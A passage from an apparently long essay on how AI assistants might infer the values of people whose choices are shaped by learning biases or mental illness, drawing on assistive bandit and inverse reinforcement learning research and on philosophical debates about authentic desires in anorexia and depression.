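The formula for Q* applies only while the singer keeps going to rehearsals, because her expectation changes only when she attends.

Even someone with no bias can get stuck in this way. For example, a singer might have a learning rate of 0.3 for good and bad evenings alike and start with the correct expectation of +0.2. One bad evening lowers it to −0.16. If staying home is worth 0 and she always picks the option she expects to be better, she never goes back. Mistaken pessimism therefore tends to last longer than mistaken optimism, because a singer who expected too much would keep attending and her disappointments would correct her.

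This is usually called the "hot stove effect" (*A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*), after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. The effect is strongest for options whose results vary a lot, because they are more likely to produce one very bad experience. A 2007 analysis by Jerker Denrell, cited in Homma and Takezawa's *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* (2024), shows that a learner with no dislike of risk can come to avoid risky options simply because it learns only about the options it chooses.

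Whether people correct a false impression also depends on how good the alternative is. *The road not taken* describes an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people chose repeatedly between two identical options. The researchers first made one seem better by presenting it more often. When both options paid off 25 per cent of the time, people tried them about equally and lost the false impression. When both paid off 75 per cent of the time, people tended to settle on one early and keep the false impression to the end. Similarly, a singer with pleasant evenings at home has little reason to find out whether she is wrong about the choir. An assistant that learned to fill those evenings with films she likes could help preserve her mistake.

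Avoidance can preserve a low expectation, but it does not explain how the expectation became low. *Computation in Psychotherapy* makes this point about Susie, who is anxious about coffee shops. Staying away from them keeps her anxiety from falling but does not increase it. The choir singer's six absences may all come from one belief that she formed after three bad rehearsals. A system that counts each absence as new evidence of dislike will become more confident without learning anything new about how the singer finds rehearsals.

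### Helping someone who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens when a robot tries to help a person who is still learning what they like. A "bandit", named after slot machines, is a choice between options with unknown payoffs. In each round the person asks for an option, the robot provides either that option or a different one, and the person experiences the reward. The robot sees only the person's requests, not the rewards.

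If the person already knows what they like and makes only random slips, the robot can simply provide whatever they have asked for most often, and it will make only a limited number of mistakes. But Chan and colleagues prove that this strategy can fail permanently with a greedy learner, who always asks for the option that has done best so far. Suppose a newcomer can either go to choir or spend the evening at home, and she already knows how much she enjoys being at home. After an unlucky first rehearsal she asks to stay at home, and before long that is her most frequent request. From then on she and the robot choose home every time. The robot concludes from her early bad luck that she prefers home, and neither of them learns that the choir would have been better.

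A robot that models the person's learning can avoid this trap. It provides every option from time to time, but less and less often, and otherwise provides the one the person has requested most. As long as the person most often requests whatever has done best so far, the robot eventually provides the best option almost all the time.

Chan and colleagues simulated a robot helping a person choose among four options over 50 rounds, and measured the effect of giving the robot a wrong model of the person. One simulated person usually asked for the best option so far and occasionally picked at random. A robot that modelled this correctly gained the person 2.13 extra rewards on average, while a robot that assumed the person already knew their preferences lost them 3.95. For most of the learning strategies, help based on that assumption was worse than no help. A robot that modelled the person as learning,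 but in the wrong way, could also do harm, although one trained on the simple strategy described above helped all the other imperfect learners.

The robot did best when it was helping one of the worst learners, a person who follows "win-stay, lose-shift". This person repeats a choice if it was just rewarded and otherwise switches at random. Acting alone, they never settle on the best option, because they abandon it every time it goes unrewarded. But the robot can infer from each request whether the last choice was rewarded, so it can keep the records that the person doesn't. With the robot's help, the person got 3.5 fewer rewards than they would have by always having the best option, close to the shortfall of 3.2 for the best strategy acting alone.

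This offers some hope for people who over-react to bad experiences. If someone drops an activity after each bad evening but later returns, an assistant can infer a good deal about how the evenings went. It learns much less from someone who has stopped going. The simulated robot could solve that problem by choosing the activity itself, since it had the final say in every round. For a real assistant, even prompting the person to try again raises a question of paternalism. The people in these experiments were all simple computer strategies, and nobody knows which of them, if any, a depressed person resembles.

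Later work has extended the theory without covering the choir case. The proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues that an observer can recover a learner's rewards also covers situations that change as the person acts, but the guarantee holds only once the person has tried every option. The limit on the observer's error is inversely proportional to how often the person makes their rarest choice, so it is ten times looser if they make that choice once in a hundred occasions rather than once in ten. A singer who hardly ever attends therefore gives the observer very little evidence. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preferences to change from one round to the next, but assumes that the person always knows their current ones. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) studies the choice between serving what a person knows now and giving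 them chances to learn, which may take longer to bring benefits. The best policy depends on how well the person learns and how much they value later results.

### What a wrong model costs and a right one reveals

Over-learning is only one way a person can depart from ideal choice. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared several others, including short-sightedness, pessimism, an exaggerated sense of control and ordinary noise. They used simulated people because nobody can check an inference about a real person's rewards against the truth. In their main experiment, each simulated person had one of 64 possible reward functions and moved through one of 20 small artificial worlds. An observer watched up to 30 steps and calculated the probability of each reward function.

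When the observer assumed that a systematically biased person was only making random errors, its conclusions could be worse than its starting guess. It often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

More surprisingly, a biased person could reveal more than a perfectly rational one if the observer knew the bias exactly. Random noise is the simplest example. A perfect chooser always picks the choir over home, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 1, so their choices don't reveal how much they prefer it. A noisy chooser with β = 2 picks it 55 per cent of the time in the first case and 88 per cent in the second. Short-sighted drivers in a simulated traffic scene were informative for a similar reason. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they liked speed, so an observer learned almost nothing about this preference.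 Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, and the observer gained about half of the available information.

Symptoms could in theory also make a person's values easier to infer, but only with a precise model of that person's bias, which psychiatry cannot yet provide. The later dispute between Hong and colleagues and Skalse and Abate did not settle how accurate an approximate model would have to be.

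### Learning the bias and the values together

A system can try to estimate a person's bias from the same behaviour it uses to infer their values, instead of assuming the bias in advance. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for temptation, which they modelled by giving extra weight to immediate rewards. In one of their examples, a woman sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and ends up eating there. A standard system would infer that she prefers doughnuts, but that preference doesn't easily explain why she took the route to the café. Given two outings on which someone chose the doughnut shop and one on which they chose the café, their system gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café.

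That is only slightly better than even, and it depends on what the system assumed beforehand. It would be higher if the system had assumed that large random errors were less likely. Another person takes a long detour to the café, perhaps to avoid passing the doughnuts. But if a noodle shop on the detour is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. With only a few observations, the system should give a list of possible explanations with a probability for each.

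In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to infer what a simulated person wanted without specifying possible biases in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how the person planned, then used it to infer the person's rewards. Because behaviour alone is compatible with any reward function, they needed an extra assumption. In one version, they gave the system the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. It learned how the person planned from those and used this to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other version, they gave the system no rewards. It initially assumed that the person planned almost perfectly, then adjusted that assumption to fit the data.

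Acting on the inferred rewards earned roughly 85 to 90 per cent of the maximum reward on average, compared with 80 per cent when the same kind of network modelled the person's choices as noisy. But the network planned imperfectly, which reduced the reward by more than learning the bias increased it. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, using an exact model of planning earned 98 per cent of the maximum, while using the learned models earned about 87 per cent.

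When Shah and colleagues removed the assumption of near-perfect planning, the result fell to about 3 per cent of the maximum. Yet this version was better at predicting the simulated person's moves in new surroundings. When that person was a perfect planner, for example, it predicted 72 per cent of the moves, while the version that kept the assumption predicted 64 per cent. A developer who chose between the two systems by their predictions would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

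Recent work with human players raises the same difficulty. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inferred both people's rewards and how far ahead they looked, which could vary from moment to moment. Fifty-two people played a road-crossing game and 47 played a motorway-overtaking game. Allowing foresight to vary raised the share of moves the system predicted correctly from 55 to 65 per cent in the road-crossing game and from 63 to 72 per cent in the overtaking game. A program that copied the players without inferring any rewards did better still, at 69 and 79 per cent. More anxious players varied their foresight less in the road-crossing game, but this link was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how well people played. The researchers warn against using the measure for diagnosis.

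The choir singer's assistant probably lacks the data these methods require. It has no set of occasions on which somebody knows her true rewards, and her illness casts doubt on the assumption that she plans almost perfectly. Gillan and colleagues' laboratory game lasted 200 trials, and a choir that meets forty times a year would take five years to provide as many. Even laboratory data may not be enough. In *Modeling changes in probabilistic reinforcement learning during adolescence*, the researchers could not reliably recover people's learning rates for bad outcomes, which are one of the two terms in the choir correction's ratio. Combining evidence from her other activities would help only if she learned the same way in all of them, but people's learning rates in one laboratory task have not predicted their rates in another.

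### When fast learning from bad outcomes is not a bias

Fast learning makes sense when circumstances are changing, as when the bakery hires a new chef. When only the bad outcomes are changing, it makes sense to learn faster from those. Pulcu and Browning (2017), in *Affective bias as a rational response*, asked 30 people to choose repeatedly between two shapes. On every trial, one shape hid a win of 15 pence, and either the same shape or the other hid a loss of 15 pence. In one block of 80 trials, the shape more likely to hide the loss kept changing while the odds for the win stayed the same, and in another block this was reversed. People learned faster from whichever kind of outcome was more changeable. In the first block, they would have looked negatively biased to an observer who did not know that the odds for the loss kept changing, although they were responding sensibly.

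Simulations give similar results. In *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, a low learning rate for bad surprises worked well in a stable environment. A high rate worked well in a changing one, probably because a change for the worse begins with a run of bad surprises. Homma and Takezawa let learning rates evolve over 5,000 generations of simulated decision-makers. When the safer option gave better rewards, the average rate for bad surprises ended between 0.63 and 0.93. In most of the tasks where the riskier option gave better rewards, it ended below 0.25.

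Removing a person's caution can therefore leave them worse off when that caution suits the environment. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, gave a robot an exact model of a simulated person's risk aversion and had the robot correct for it. The correction lowered the person's average return from 161 to 159 when the safer option was better and raised it from 82 to 84 when the riskier option was better, though that gain was not statistically significant.

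Suppose the singer's conductor has good spells and bad spells, each lasting weeks. In good spells 80 per cent of rehearsals are good, so the average rehearsal is worth +0.6. In bad spells only 20 per cent are good, and the average is −0.6. If good spells take up two thirds of the year, 60 per cent of all rehearsals are good and the overall average is +0.2, as in the original example. But after three bad evenings in a row, she is right to expect another bad one. A system that "corrected" her expectation to +0.2 would send her back in the middle of a bad spell.

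She could still stay cautious for longer than is useful, because she won't find out that a bad spell has ended if she stays at home. Trimmer, Higginson and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive learning can result in a failure to profit from good conditions*, argue that a rule that suits a changing world can leave an animal inactive after its circumstances improve, much as low mood can persist in depression. A sensible way of learning can therefore produce a mistaken belief, so the assistant might help by telling her that the conductor has calmed down, without assuming that anything is wrong with how she learns.

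Some researchers have found that anxious and depressed people fail to adjust their learning rates, and *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology* reports this for both rewards and punishments. If that is the problem, one high learning rate is weak evidence of a disorder. An assistant would need to know whether the singer learns more slowly when her life is stable. To judge that, it would need information about the choir as well as about her, such as how other members found the same rehearsals.

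## Tests for whether a value is a person's own

If the assistant knew how the rehearsals went, how the other singers felt about them and how quickly the choir singer learns from a bad evening, it could explain how she came to want to leave the choir. It would still have to decide whether that wish counts as her own or only an effect of her depression.

An authentic value is one that is the person's own, and philosophers disagree about what makes it so. Ahlin (2017), in *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires*, groups most of their theories by the criterion they use: whether the person approves of a desire, whether it fits with their other desires, or whether it arose in the right way. Many economists and some philosophers instead ask what the person would want if they were well informed and made no mistakes. These tests all differ from tests of competence. Bergamin,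 Luigjes and colleagues (2022), in *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry*, describe competence as the ability to form goals and act on them effectively, and someone can be very good at pursuing a goal that is not their own.

### What the person approves of

The best-known account comes from Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. People have desires for things, such as a cigarette, and desires about their own desires, such as a wish to be free of the craving. On this account, a desire is a person's own if they identify with it on reflection. A man who washes his hands all day and longs to lose the urge does not identify with it, so it is not his own, however often he acts on it. A value learner would need to know what he thinks of the urge, and could find out by asking him or by noticing that he has sought treatment.

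Approval works less well as a test when a condition changes what people approve of. Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease through electrodes in the brain, and it occasionally alters a patient's personality. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) describes a 70-year-old man who became hypersexual during this treatment and realised afterwards that he could not control urges he did not want. The paper also discusses a patient who develops similar urges and approves of them. By the approval test, only the second patient's urges are authentic, although the electrodes caused the urges in both.

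Frankfurt's example of a willing addict, who craves a drug and is glad to, raises the same problem. So do many people with anorexia nervosa, who restrict their eating to a dangerous degree for fear of gaining weight. *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity problems* (Ahlin Marceta, 2020) quotes one of them: "I wasn't really bothered about dying, as long as I died thin." If she still stands by that after thinking it over, the value is hers under this account.

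There is also a threat of infinite regress, because if a craving needs the approval of a higher desire, that desire seems to need approval too. Frankfurt later answered that the process stops when a person commits to a desire wholeheartedly. But as Pugh and colleagues report, Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope object that this doesn't help someone decide which of two conflicting desires to commit to. An assistant would face the same difficulty if the singer wrote on Monday that she wished she still wanted to sing, and on Thursday that choir had always been a waste of time.

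Wavering of this kind is not always a symptom. Bergamin and colleagues mention a woman who must choose between her daughter's dance recital and an important meeting at work. She approves of both desires, and her conflict accurately reflects what she values.

### How well it fits with the person's other values

A second approach is to test whether a desire fits with the rest of a person's life. John Christman requires that the person could, on reflection, accept the desire as part of their life story. Pugh and colleagues defend a related view, in which the true self consists of lasting values and rational beliefs that are compatible with one another. People can still change a great deal, as long as the change makes sense to them in terms of something they already valued. For example, Scrooge stops being a miser after the ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised, which he already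 thought was a bad way to die.

To apply this, a value learner would need a long record of the person's life and some idea of their reasons. The singer's assistant has years of messages. If she says she is leaving to look after a new grandchild, and her family has always come first, the change makes sense. It also makes sense if she says she is holding the other altos back, because she has always hated letting people down. But this second reason depends on a belief that depression may have distorted. Pugh and colleagues require the belief to be rational, so what the other altos think of her singing is relevant.

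When a desire fits poorly with a person's other desires, the mismatch alone doesn't show which of them to reject. Ahlin imagines Anna, a young ballet dancer who loves dancing more than anything else and has given up relationships for it. She injures her leg and refuses minor surgery, although she understands that without it she risks an amputation that would end her career. No illness or outside pressure explains the refusal. Her doctor thinks it is out of character but cannot rule out that the refusal is authentic and the years of ambition were not. Ahlin compares Anna to someone who surprises everyone close to her by revealing that she is gay. That person's desire conflicts with everything she has shown them before, but the conflict is no reason to think the desire isn't hers.

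Checking whether a value fits the rest of a person's life is an especially risky test for a system that learns from records. The longer someone has hidden a desire, or lived by a value they never examined, the more evidence the system will have against the change when they express the desire or give up the value. A long illness creates the opposite problem, because after enough years the values that came with it may fit together better than anything else in the person's life, and the system may wrongly accept them as the person's own.

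### Where the value came from

Another test of whether a value is a person's own is what caused it. Jon Elster held that desires are not authentic when irrelevant causes shape them without the person's knowledge. The clearest example in Ahlin (2018), *What Justifies Judgments of Inauthenticity?*, is a 40-year-old man who suddenly developed a sexual interest in children. Doctors found a brain tumour. The interest disappeared when surgeons removed the tumour and came back when it regrew. The man had joined a 12-step programme to overcome his desires.

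A value learner would need to know whether a desire appeared after its suspected cause and went away when that cause did. Dopamine drugs can cause gambling that often follows this pattern. By this test, the desire to gamble is not the patient's own, even if the patient approves of it at the time.

Every value has causes that the person did not choose. Ahlin Marceta discusses a boy whose mother beat him if he did not practise the piano. He grows up to love playing, while still condemning what she did. If a bad origin makes a desire inauthentic, his love of the piano is not his own. In another example, a crime boss raises his son Edgar to be selfish and violent by encouraging some impulses and discouraging others, as any parent does. Many people feel that Edgar's cruelty is not authentic, but the same methods produce kindness in other families. Elster's positive standard counts desires as authentic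 only if people have deliberately chosen or shaped them, which would exclude most of what anyone learned to love as a child.

An unusual cause can also produce a value that the person welcomes. Ahlin retells Oliver Sacks's case of a 90-year-old woman, shy all her life, who began to joke and flirt with young men because syphilis from her youth had reached her brain. She asked her doctors to stop the disease getting worse but not to cure it, because she enjoyed the change. Tess, a patient described by the psychiatrist Peter Kramer, became depressed again months after stopping Prozac and told Kramer that she was not herself. A value learner that discounted every wish that began with medication would discount what Tess wanted when she was well.

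The table shows how these accounts would classify five people.

| Person | Approval | Fit | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man who hates his urge to wash | Not his | Not his | Not his, if OCD causes it |
| Addict who is glad to be one | Theirs | Theirs, if long established | Not theirs, if the drug causes it |
| Woman with long-standing anorexia who stands by thinness | Hers | Possibly hers | Not hers, if anorexia causes it |
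| Pianist whose mother beat him | His | His | Not his |
| Woman who surprises everyone by saying she is gay | Hers | Not hers, judging by her record | Hers |

The accounts agree only about the man who hates washing, and asking him could have settled his case. A developer who built one account into an AI would therefore be choosing whom to believe in the harder cases.

### What the person would want without mistakes

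A value learner could instead try to infer what someone would choose if they had all the relevant facts and reasoned perfectly. This is often sensible. If the singer wants to resign because she mistakenly thinks the choir has moved to a night when she works, her request is poor evidence of what she wants. The assistant only needs to know that the night hasn't changed and tell her.

Applying the test to all of a person's choices is much more ambitious. The system would need a list of the person's errors, a way to remove their effects, and some reason to expect that a definite set of preferences would remain. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenged that last assumption in 2016. They argued that economists who try to "purify" people's preferences imagine a rational agent inside each person and a faulty psychology that distorts the agent's wishes before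 they become choices. Psychologists have not found such an agent, and removing someone's errors might not leave consistent preferences.

A customer might take cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is there. They know what both contain and have made no error of logic. They want whatever they see first. Better information and sharper reasoning would not reveal whether they "really" prefer cake, because there may be no answer that holds for both arrangements.

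This objection applies to the division between planner and reward function in inverse reinforcement learning. The reward function corresponds to the inner agent, and the planner to the faulty psychology. A system designed to find a reward function will report one even if the person has no settled preferences. The singer might want to go to choir when a friend offers her a lift and want to stay in when nobody calls, without being mistaken either time.

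Defenders of the test can reply that it needs only a few clear errors to correct, not a complete inner agent. That works for errors of fact, such as mistaking the night of a rehearsal, but not for the woman who would rather die than gain weight, if she knows the risks and has made no error in reasoning. To correct her preference, someone would have to treat the preference itself as the mistake, and some psychiatrists and philosophers have argued for something close to this.

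### Anorexia and "pathological" values

Doctors often describe the symptoms of anorexia as ego-syntonic, meaning that patients experience them as part of themselves. Mulkerrin, Bamford and Serpell (2016), in *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?*, give the example of someone who values discipline and sees her severe dieting as a way of practising it and her very low weight as proof that she has it.

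In 2006 Jacinta Tan and colleagues published a study in which they interviewed ten female patients with anorexia, aged 13 to 21, and eight sets of parents. They also gave the patients the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool, a standard test of whether someone can make a treatment decision. Grisso and Appelbaum (2006) note in *Appreciating anorexia* that the patients typically had no difficulty understanding the illness and its possible consequences, or reasoning about treatment. Yet some of them put thinness above almost everything else. When an interviewer asked one patient why being thin was so important, she could say only that it was all she wanted.

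Tan's team called values like this pathological. Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues (2016), in *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, review the debate that followed. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. A patient can understand her treatment, reason well about it and accept that she is ill, and still refuse it.
2. She refuses because she values thinness more than her health, or even her life.
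3. She has this value because of her anorexia and would not otherwise have it.
4. A value that someone has only because of a mental disorder is not authentically theirs.
5. A decision that rests on such a value is not fully the person's own, however well she reasons.

It follows that a patient who passes the standard test may still not be competent to refuse treatment.

Many patients pass the mental capacity test. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study in which clinicians judged that 46 of 70 women with anorexia had full mental capacity. Grisso and Appelbaum, whose criteria underlie the test, replied to Tan's team that it already covers the troubling cases, because some patients believe they are fat when they are dangerously thin and so fail to appreciate their situation. Hermann and colleagues answer that this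 confuses beliefs with values. A patient who thinks she is fat can be wrong about her body, but ranking thinness above life is not a factual error. The two can occur together. In Ahlin Marceta (2018), *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy*, one patient recalls that part of her had not believed she might die, and that she was too unhappy to care.

Patients' values are also more mixed than the argument suggests. Mulkerrin and colleagues interviewed eight women with anorexia or a closely related diagnosis. All eight saw the illness as expressing principles such as self-control and hard work, but seven also described it as sabotaging other things they valued. The four who struggled to say what their values were tended to weigh less than the others, so starvation may have impaired their thinking. The sample is small and came from eating disorder clinics, where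 women with doubts about the illness may be easier to find. Still, a value learner that observed only what these women ate would have missed the conflict.

### Does the illness cause the value?

Doctors diagnose anorexia partly from an intense fear of becoming fat, so saying that a patient values thinness because she has anorexia risks being circular. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports a similar criticism that some capacity assessors presume incapacity from the diagnosis itself. Ahlin Marceta adds that inauthenticity is not among the diagnostic criteria, so a diagnosis alone cannot establish that a value is inauthentic.

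The causal claim could still be true, but it needs separate evidence. Some comes from work reviewed by Hermann and colleagues, which indicates that the extreme value on thinness tends to fade as the illness does. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, also note research suggesting that patients can change their minds about compulsion afterwards. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about the man with the tumour, because treatment for anorexia includes a good deal of persuasion. A value may fade because therapists argued against it, and people who are talked out of a belief do not usually conclude that it was never theirs.

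A value may also precede the illness and help cause it. Ahlin Marceta points out that a patient might have developed anorexia because she already cared so much about her weight. Mulkerrin and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who take socially admired principles to extremes may be more vulnerable to the illness. If so, the patient valued discipline before she became ill, and treating everything that resembles the illness as foreign would discard part of who she already was.

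### When the illness becomes part of who someone is

Even a value that began as a symptom might become a person's own. Hope, Tan and colleagues interviewed 29 young women with anorexia. Almost all of the women talked about an authentic self without being asked about authenticity, according to Therapy Toronto's *Anorexia nervosa study finds presence of inner conflicts over the ‘real’ self*. Many saw the illness as separate from that self, and some described a struggle for power between the two, but others did not separate them. Ahlin Marceta quotes one woman who heard the illness as another voice in her head and another who said that taking it away would remove part of her identity.

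Pugh and colleagues list further views that Erler and Hope found among people with mental disorders. Some think they have two selves and that both are authentic. Some regard the traits that medication gives them as inauthentic. Others care only about which life would be better, not which self is real. If a value learner assumed that the healthy self was always the true one, its assumption would fit the views of many of these people but conflict with those of the rest.

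We can't always compare a patient with how she was before the illness. One woman whom Mulkerrin and colleagues interviewed was 30 and had had an eating disorder for 22 years, so she had no adult life without it. Even so, she distinguished an eating disorder "mask" from another side of herself and missed things that used to make her happy. Her account gives some reason to doubt that the values that came with the illness are her own. Another woman with the same history might say that she had no other side, and Pugh and colleagues accept that she could hold anorexic values authentically if she had built a coherent life around them.

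### Is "pathological" only a word for disapproval?

Doctors generally respect a competent Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion, even when it will probably be fatal. In *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values*, Evans argues that this case has a lot in common with that of a patient with anorexia who refuses treatment. Both patients may be legally competent, both may be acting on long-held values that are central to their sense of who they are, and both disagree with their doctors about what is worth dying for. Calling the anorexic patient's values pathological does not justify overriding only that patient's refusal, because psychiatrists chose the label and their authority to override the patient is in dispute.

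*The ability to value* raises the related objection that clinicians should not decide which values are correct. A survey by Takimoto (2022), *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, suggests that doctors' opinions about patients' values affect practice. The share of doctors who believed that patients with anorexia could not make appropriate decisions ranged from 23 per cent in Japan to 35 per cent in the United States, and doctors who doubted patients' capacity gave more weight to pathological values. The survey cannot show whether concern about these values led to the doubts or the doubts came first.

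Charland (2007), in *Anorexia and the MacCAT-T Test for Mental Competence*, agreed with Tan's team that psychiatry needs some notion of pathological value. Tan's side can reasonably answer the religious comparison by pointing out that a Witness's faith does not usually begin with a condition that starves the brain, and that Witnesses do not often describe their faith as a hostile voice. But this reply depends on facts about the individual patient, such as whether she is starving or disowns the wish, and those facts make much of the distinction that the word "pathological" was supposed to make.

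In *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity*, Hope, Tan and colleagues (2013) make a broader case that relies less on judging what patients value. They argue from their interviews that anorexia can weaken a person's control over their actions, let anxiety override their beliefs, and make their preferences unstable, which in turn raises doubts about identity. A doctor could look for weakened control, overriding anxiety and unstable preferences in any patient without deciding how much thinness should matter.

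The argument from pathological values is therefore strongest for patients who already feel that the illness is alien, but the approval test gives the same answer for them with fewer assumptions. The argument was meant to settle the case of a calm, consistent patient who still values being thin, and that is where it is weakest. In her case it rests only on where the value came from, so it is incomplete without an explanation of why a disorder is a worse source of values than a harsh upbringing.

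### Can an outsider tell?

Ahlin argues that nobody can reliably tell whether another person's desire is authentic, even if one of the theories of authenticity is right. A doctor or a value learner needs a theory whose consequences an outsider can check, and Ahlin finds a different obstacle for each kind of theory.

If approval matters, the approval that counts is usually what Anna would think of her desire to refuse if she knew exactly why she had it, and nobody can observe that. Even if she did enter such a state of mind, an observer would have to establish that it was the right one and that she truly endorsed the desire. Ahlin thinks this would take brain imaging and psychological knowledge that do not exist.

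If a desire's origin determines whether it is a person's own, an observer would have to trace when and how it formed and whether she controlled the process. That might take a detailed biography, deep psychological analysis and interviews with people who knew her at the time. If the test is whether the desire fits with her others, the observer would need a complete list of her desires, including ones that will arise only in future situations. Even with that list, they would have to make a moral decision about which of two conflicting desires to reject.

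Ahlin concludes that authenticity should not be a condition of valid consent to treatment. Ahlin instead treats a surprising refusal as a reason to check that the patient has understood, perhaps by explaining again or bringing in another doctor. The argument covers only theories in which a desire's authenticity depends on how someone formed or holds it. Theories based on the desire's content avoid the problem of detecting authenticity, but are open to the objection that they impose values on the person.

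Tracing where a desire came from is too expensive for a hospital, but an AI assistant that has handled someone's messages for ten years may already have much of the history, which weakens that part of the argument. The rest still applies, because the assistant will not learn from more messages what the singer would endorse in a state of mind she has never been in, or whether to believe her old self or her new one.

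A value learner does not need certainty about whether a wish is authentic, but it has no way to check the probabilities it assigns. People usually check probabilities against outcomes. A weather forecaster, for example, can count how often it rained after giving a 70 per cent chance of rain. Nobody has a set of cases in which the authenticity of a wish is known independently, so an assistant cannot test its estimates this way.

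### A weaker standard with two conditions

Ahlin kept working on the idea in later papers, asking when an observer has good enough grounds to judge that a desire is inauthentic. Under this approach, some inauthentic desires may go undetected. The observer looks for signs that the person would disapprove of the desire if they were informed and thought about it critically. Without such signs, the observer should presume that the desire is authentic.

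Ahlin Marceta proposes two signs, both matters of degree, and requires both:

- The desire departs seriously from the person's identity as it has developed over time and as they now live it.
- The desire has an alien cause, meaning one that is not normal for how that person is otherwise made up, physically and mentally.

Neither a departure from a person's known character nor an alien cause is enough on its own to show that a value isn't theirs. Anna's refusal contradicts everything known about her, but nobody knows what caused it, so her doctor should treat it as authentic. If an imagined sugar lover develops a brain tumour that makes her crave sweets, the cause is alien, but the craving is just like the ones she already had. The case of the man whose tumour produced a sexual interest in children meets both conditions.

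The 90-year-old woman with syphilis also meets the standard, yet calling her new playfulness inauthentic seems wrong. Ahlin first excluded her by limiting the standard to people who wish to live by prevailing moral and social standards, and to desires that those standards strongly condemn. This limit is dangerous because in 1965 it would have included a gay man who wanted to be respectable, and a psychiatrist who thought homosexuality was an illness would readily have called that illness the alien cause. Ahlin acknowledged that wicked standards could enter the judgement in this way, but argued that this was less objectionable because the person accepted them. The later version drops this limit and covers only people whose medical condition may lead them to make decisions that hurt themselves or others. That is an improvement, although someone still has to decide what counts as harm.

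Ahlin Marceta applies the standard to "Amy", a fictional patient assembled from real quotations from the interviews by Tan's and Hope's teams. Amy has a body mass index of 17 and declines treatment. Her illness is a major cause of the refusal, and Ahlin Marceta counts the illness as alien because it is a disorder. It is less clear whether the refusal departs from her identity. Amy says that anorexia has made her a meaner person and that she wants to be able to eat normally, but also that anorexia is part of her and that her weight matters a great deal. Ahlin Marceta concludes that only a limited judgement of inauthenticity is justified, and would want to ask Amy more questions.

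Even that cautious verdict is circular if a cause counts as alien simply because it is a disorder, since a diagnosis alone would then meet the condition. Critics found the same circularity in Tan's argument. To avoid it, an observer would need evidence about Amy herself, such as whether the wish rises and falls with the illness. Ahlin Marceta also lists problems that the standard cannot solve, including desires that come from indoctrination, unstable sets of desires, and an illness that leaves a person with no desires.

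### The singer's request

The singer's case probably falls outside the standard. Leaving an amateur choir is not the kind of self-harm that depression can lead to, though she may lose a pleasure and some friends. If such losses were enough to meet the standard, almost any decision by a depressed person could qualify. The assistant therefore has no grounds under this standard for judging her request inauthentic, and should presume that it is hers.

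The two signs may still help the assistant decide how much to infer about her values. She has sung for nine years, so the request is a serious departure from how she has lived. It is harder to establish that the departure has an alien cause. Her depression came before the request, but so did three bad rehearsals, and disappointment with a choir is an ordinary reason to leave it. To judge which mattered more, the assistant would again need to know how the other members found those rehearsals and whether she had given up other things too.

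Suppose the rehearsals she over-learned from really were poor. Then both the rehearsals and her illness led to her wish to leave, and the standard gives no rule for deciding how much each contributed. The assistant could conclude only that her request is weaker evidence of a lasting change in her values than the same request would have been a year earlier.

She may also have no particular desire to leave. Bergamin and colleagues write that people with depression may keep their values without feeling moved to act on them, or may lose interest in the values themselves. If she resigned because nothing seemed worth the effort, the assistant has no new desire to test, only an old one that has faded. Pugh and colleagues raise a similar worry about patients left apathetic by brain stimulation. A patient with an unwelcome urge can weigh it against the benefits of treatment, but a patient who no longer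 cares about much has lost some of the concern they would need to judge how bad the apathy is.

Asking her whether she wishes she still wanted to go to the choir would help the assistant more than most of the records. If she says yes, she has disowned her lack of interest, and the assistant has good evidence that singing still matters to her. If she says no, the assistant learns less, because depression may have affected that answer too. Her answer would count for more in the first month of her illness than in its third year. By then the identity she "now lives" would include three years without singing, and returning to the choir might look like a departure from that identity.

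## When a person's values change with their mood

The singer's outlook changed once. Someone with bipolar disorder may want one thing while depressed, another while manic and a third while well, all within a year. Mood can alter how large a reward seems, so each wish can be sincere without resting on any factual mistake. An assistant that has kept all the person's messages will hold evidence for all three. Consider three invented cases:

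- A man with bipolar disorder has slept about three hours a night for a week. At four in the morning he asks his assistant to pay £40,000, his entire savings, as the deposit on a nightclub.
- A teacher in her second month of depression asks her assistant to send a letter of resignation. She writes that she has never been any good at the job.
- A lawyer decided during a severe depression that she had given her life to work she did not care about. She has now been well for three years, works part-time at a hospice and has not changed her mind.

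An assistant could follow what the person wants now, what they want when well, what they have wanted for the longest time, or what they will approve of afterwards.

| Rule | Nightclub | Resignation | Hospice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present self | Pay | Send the letter | Support the new life |
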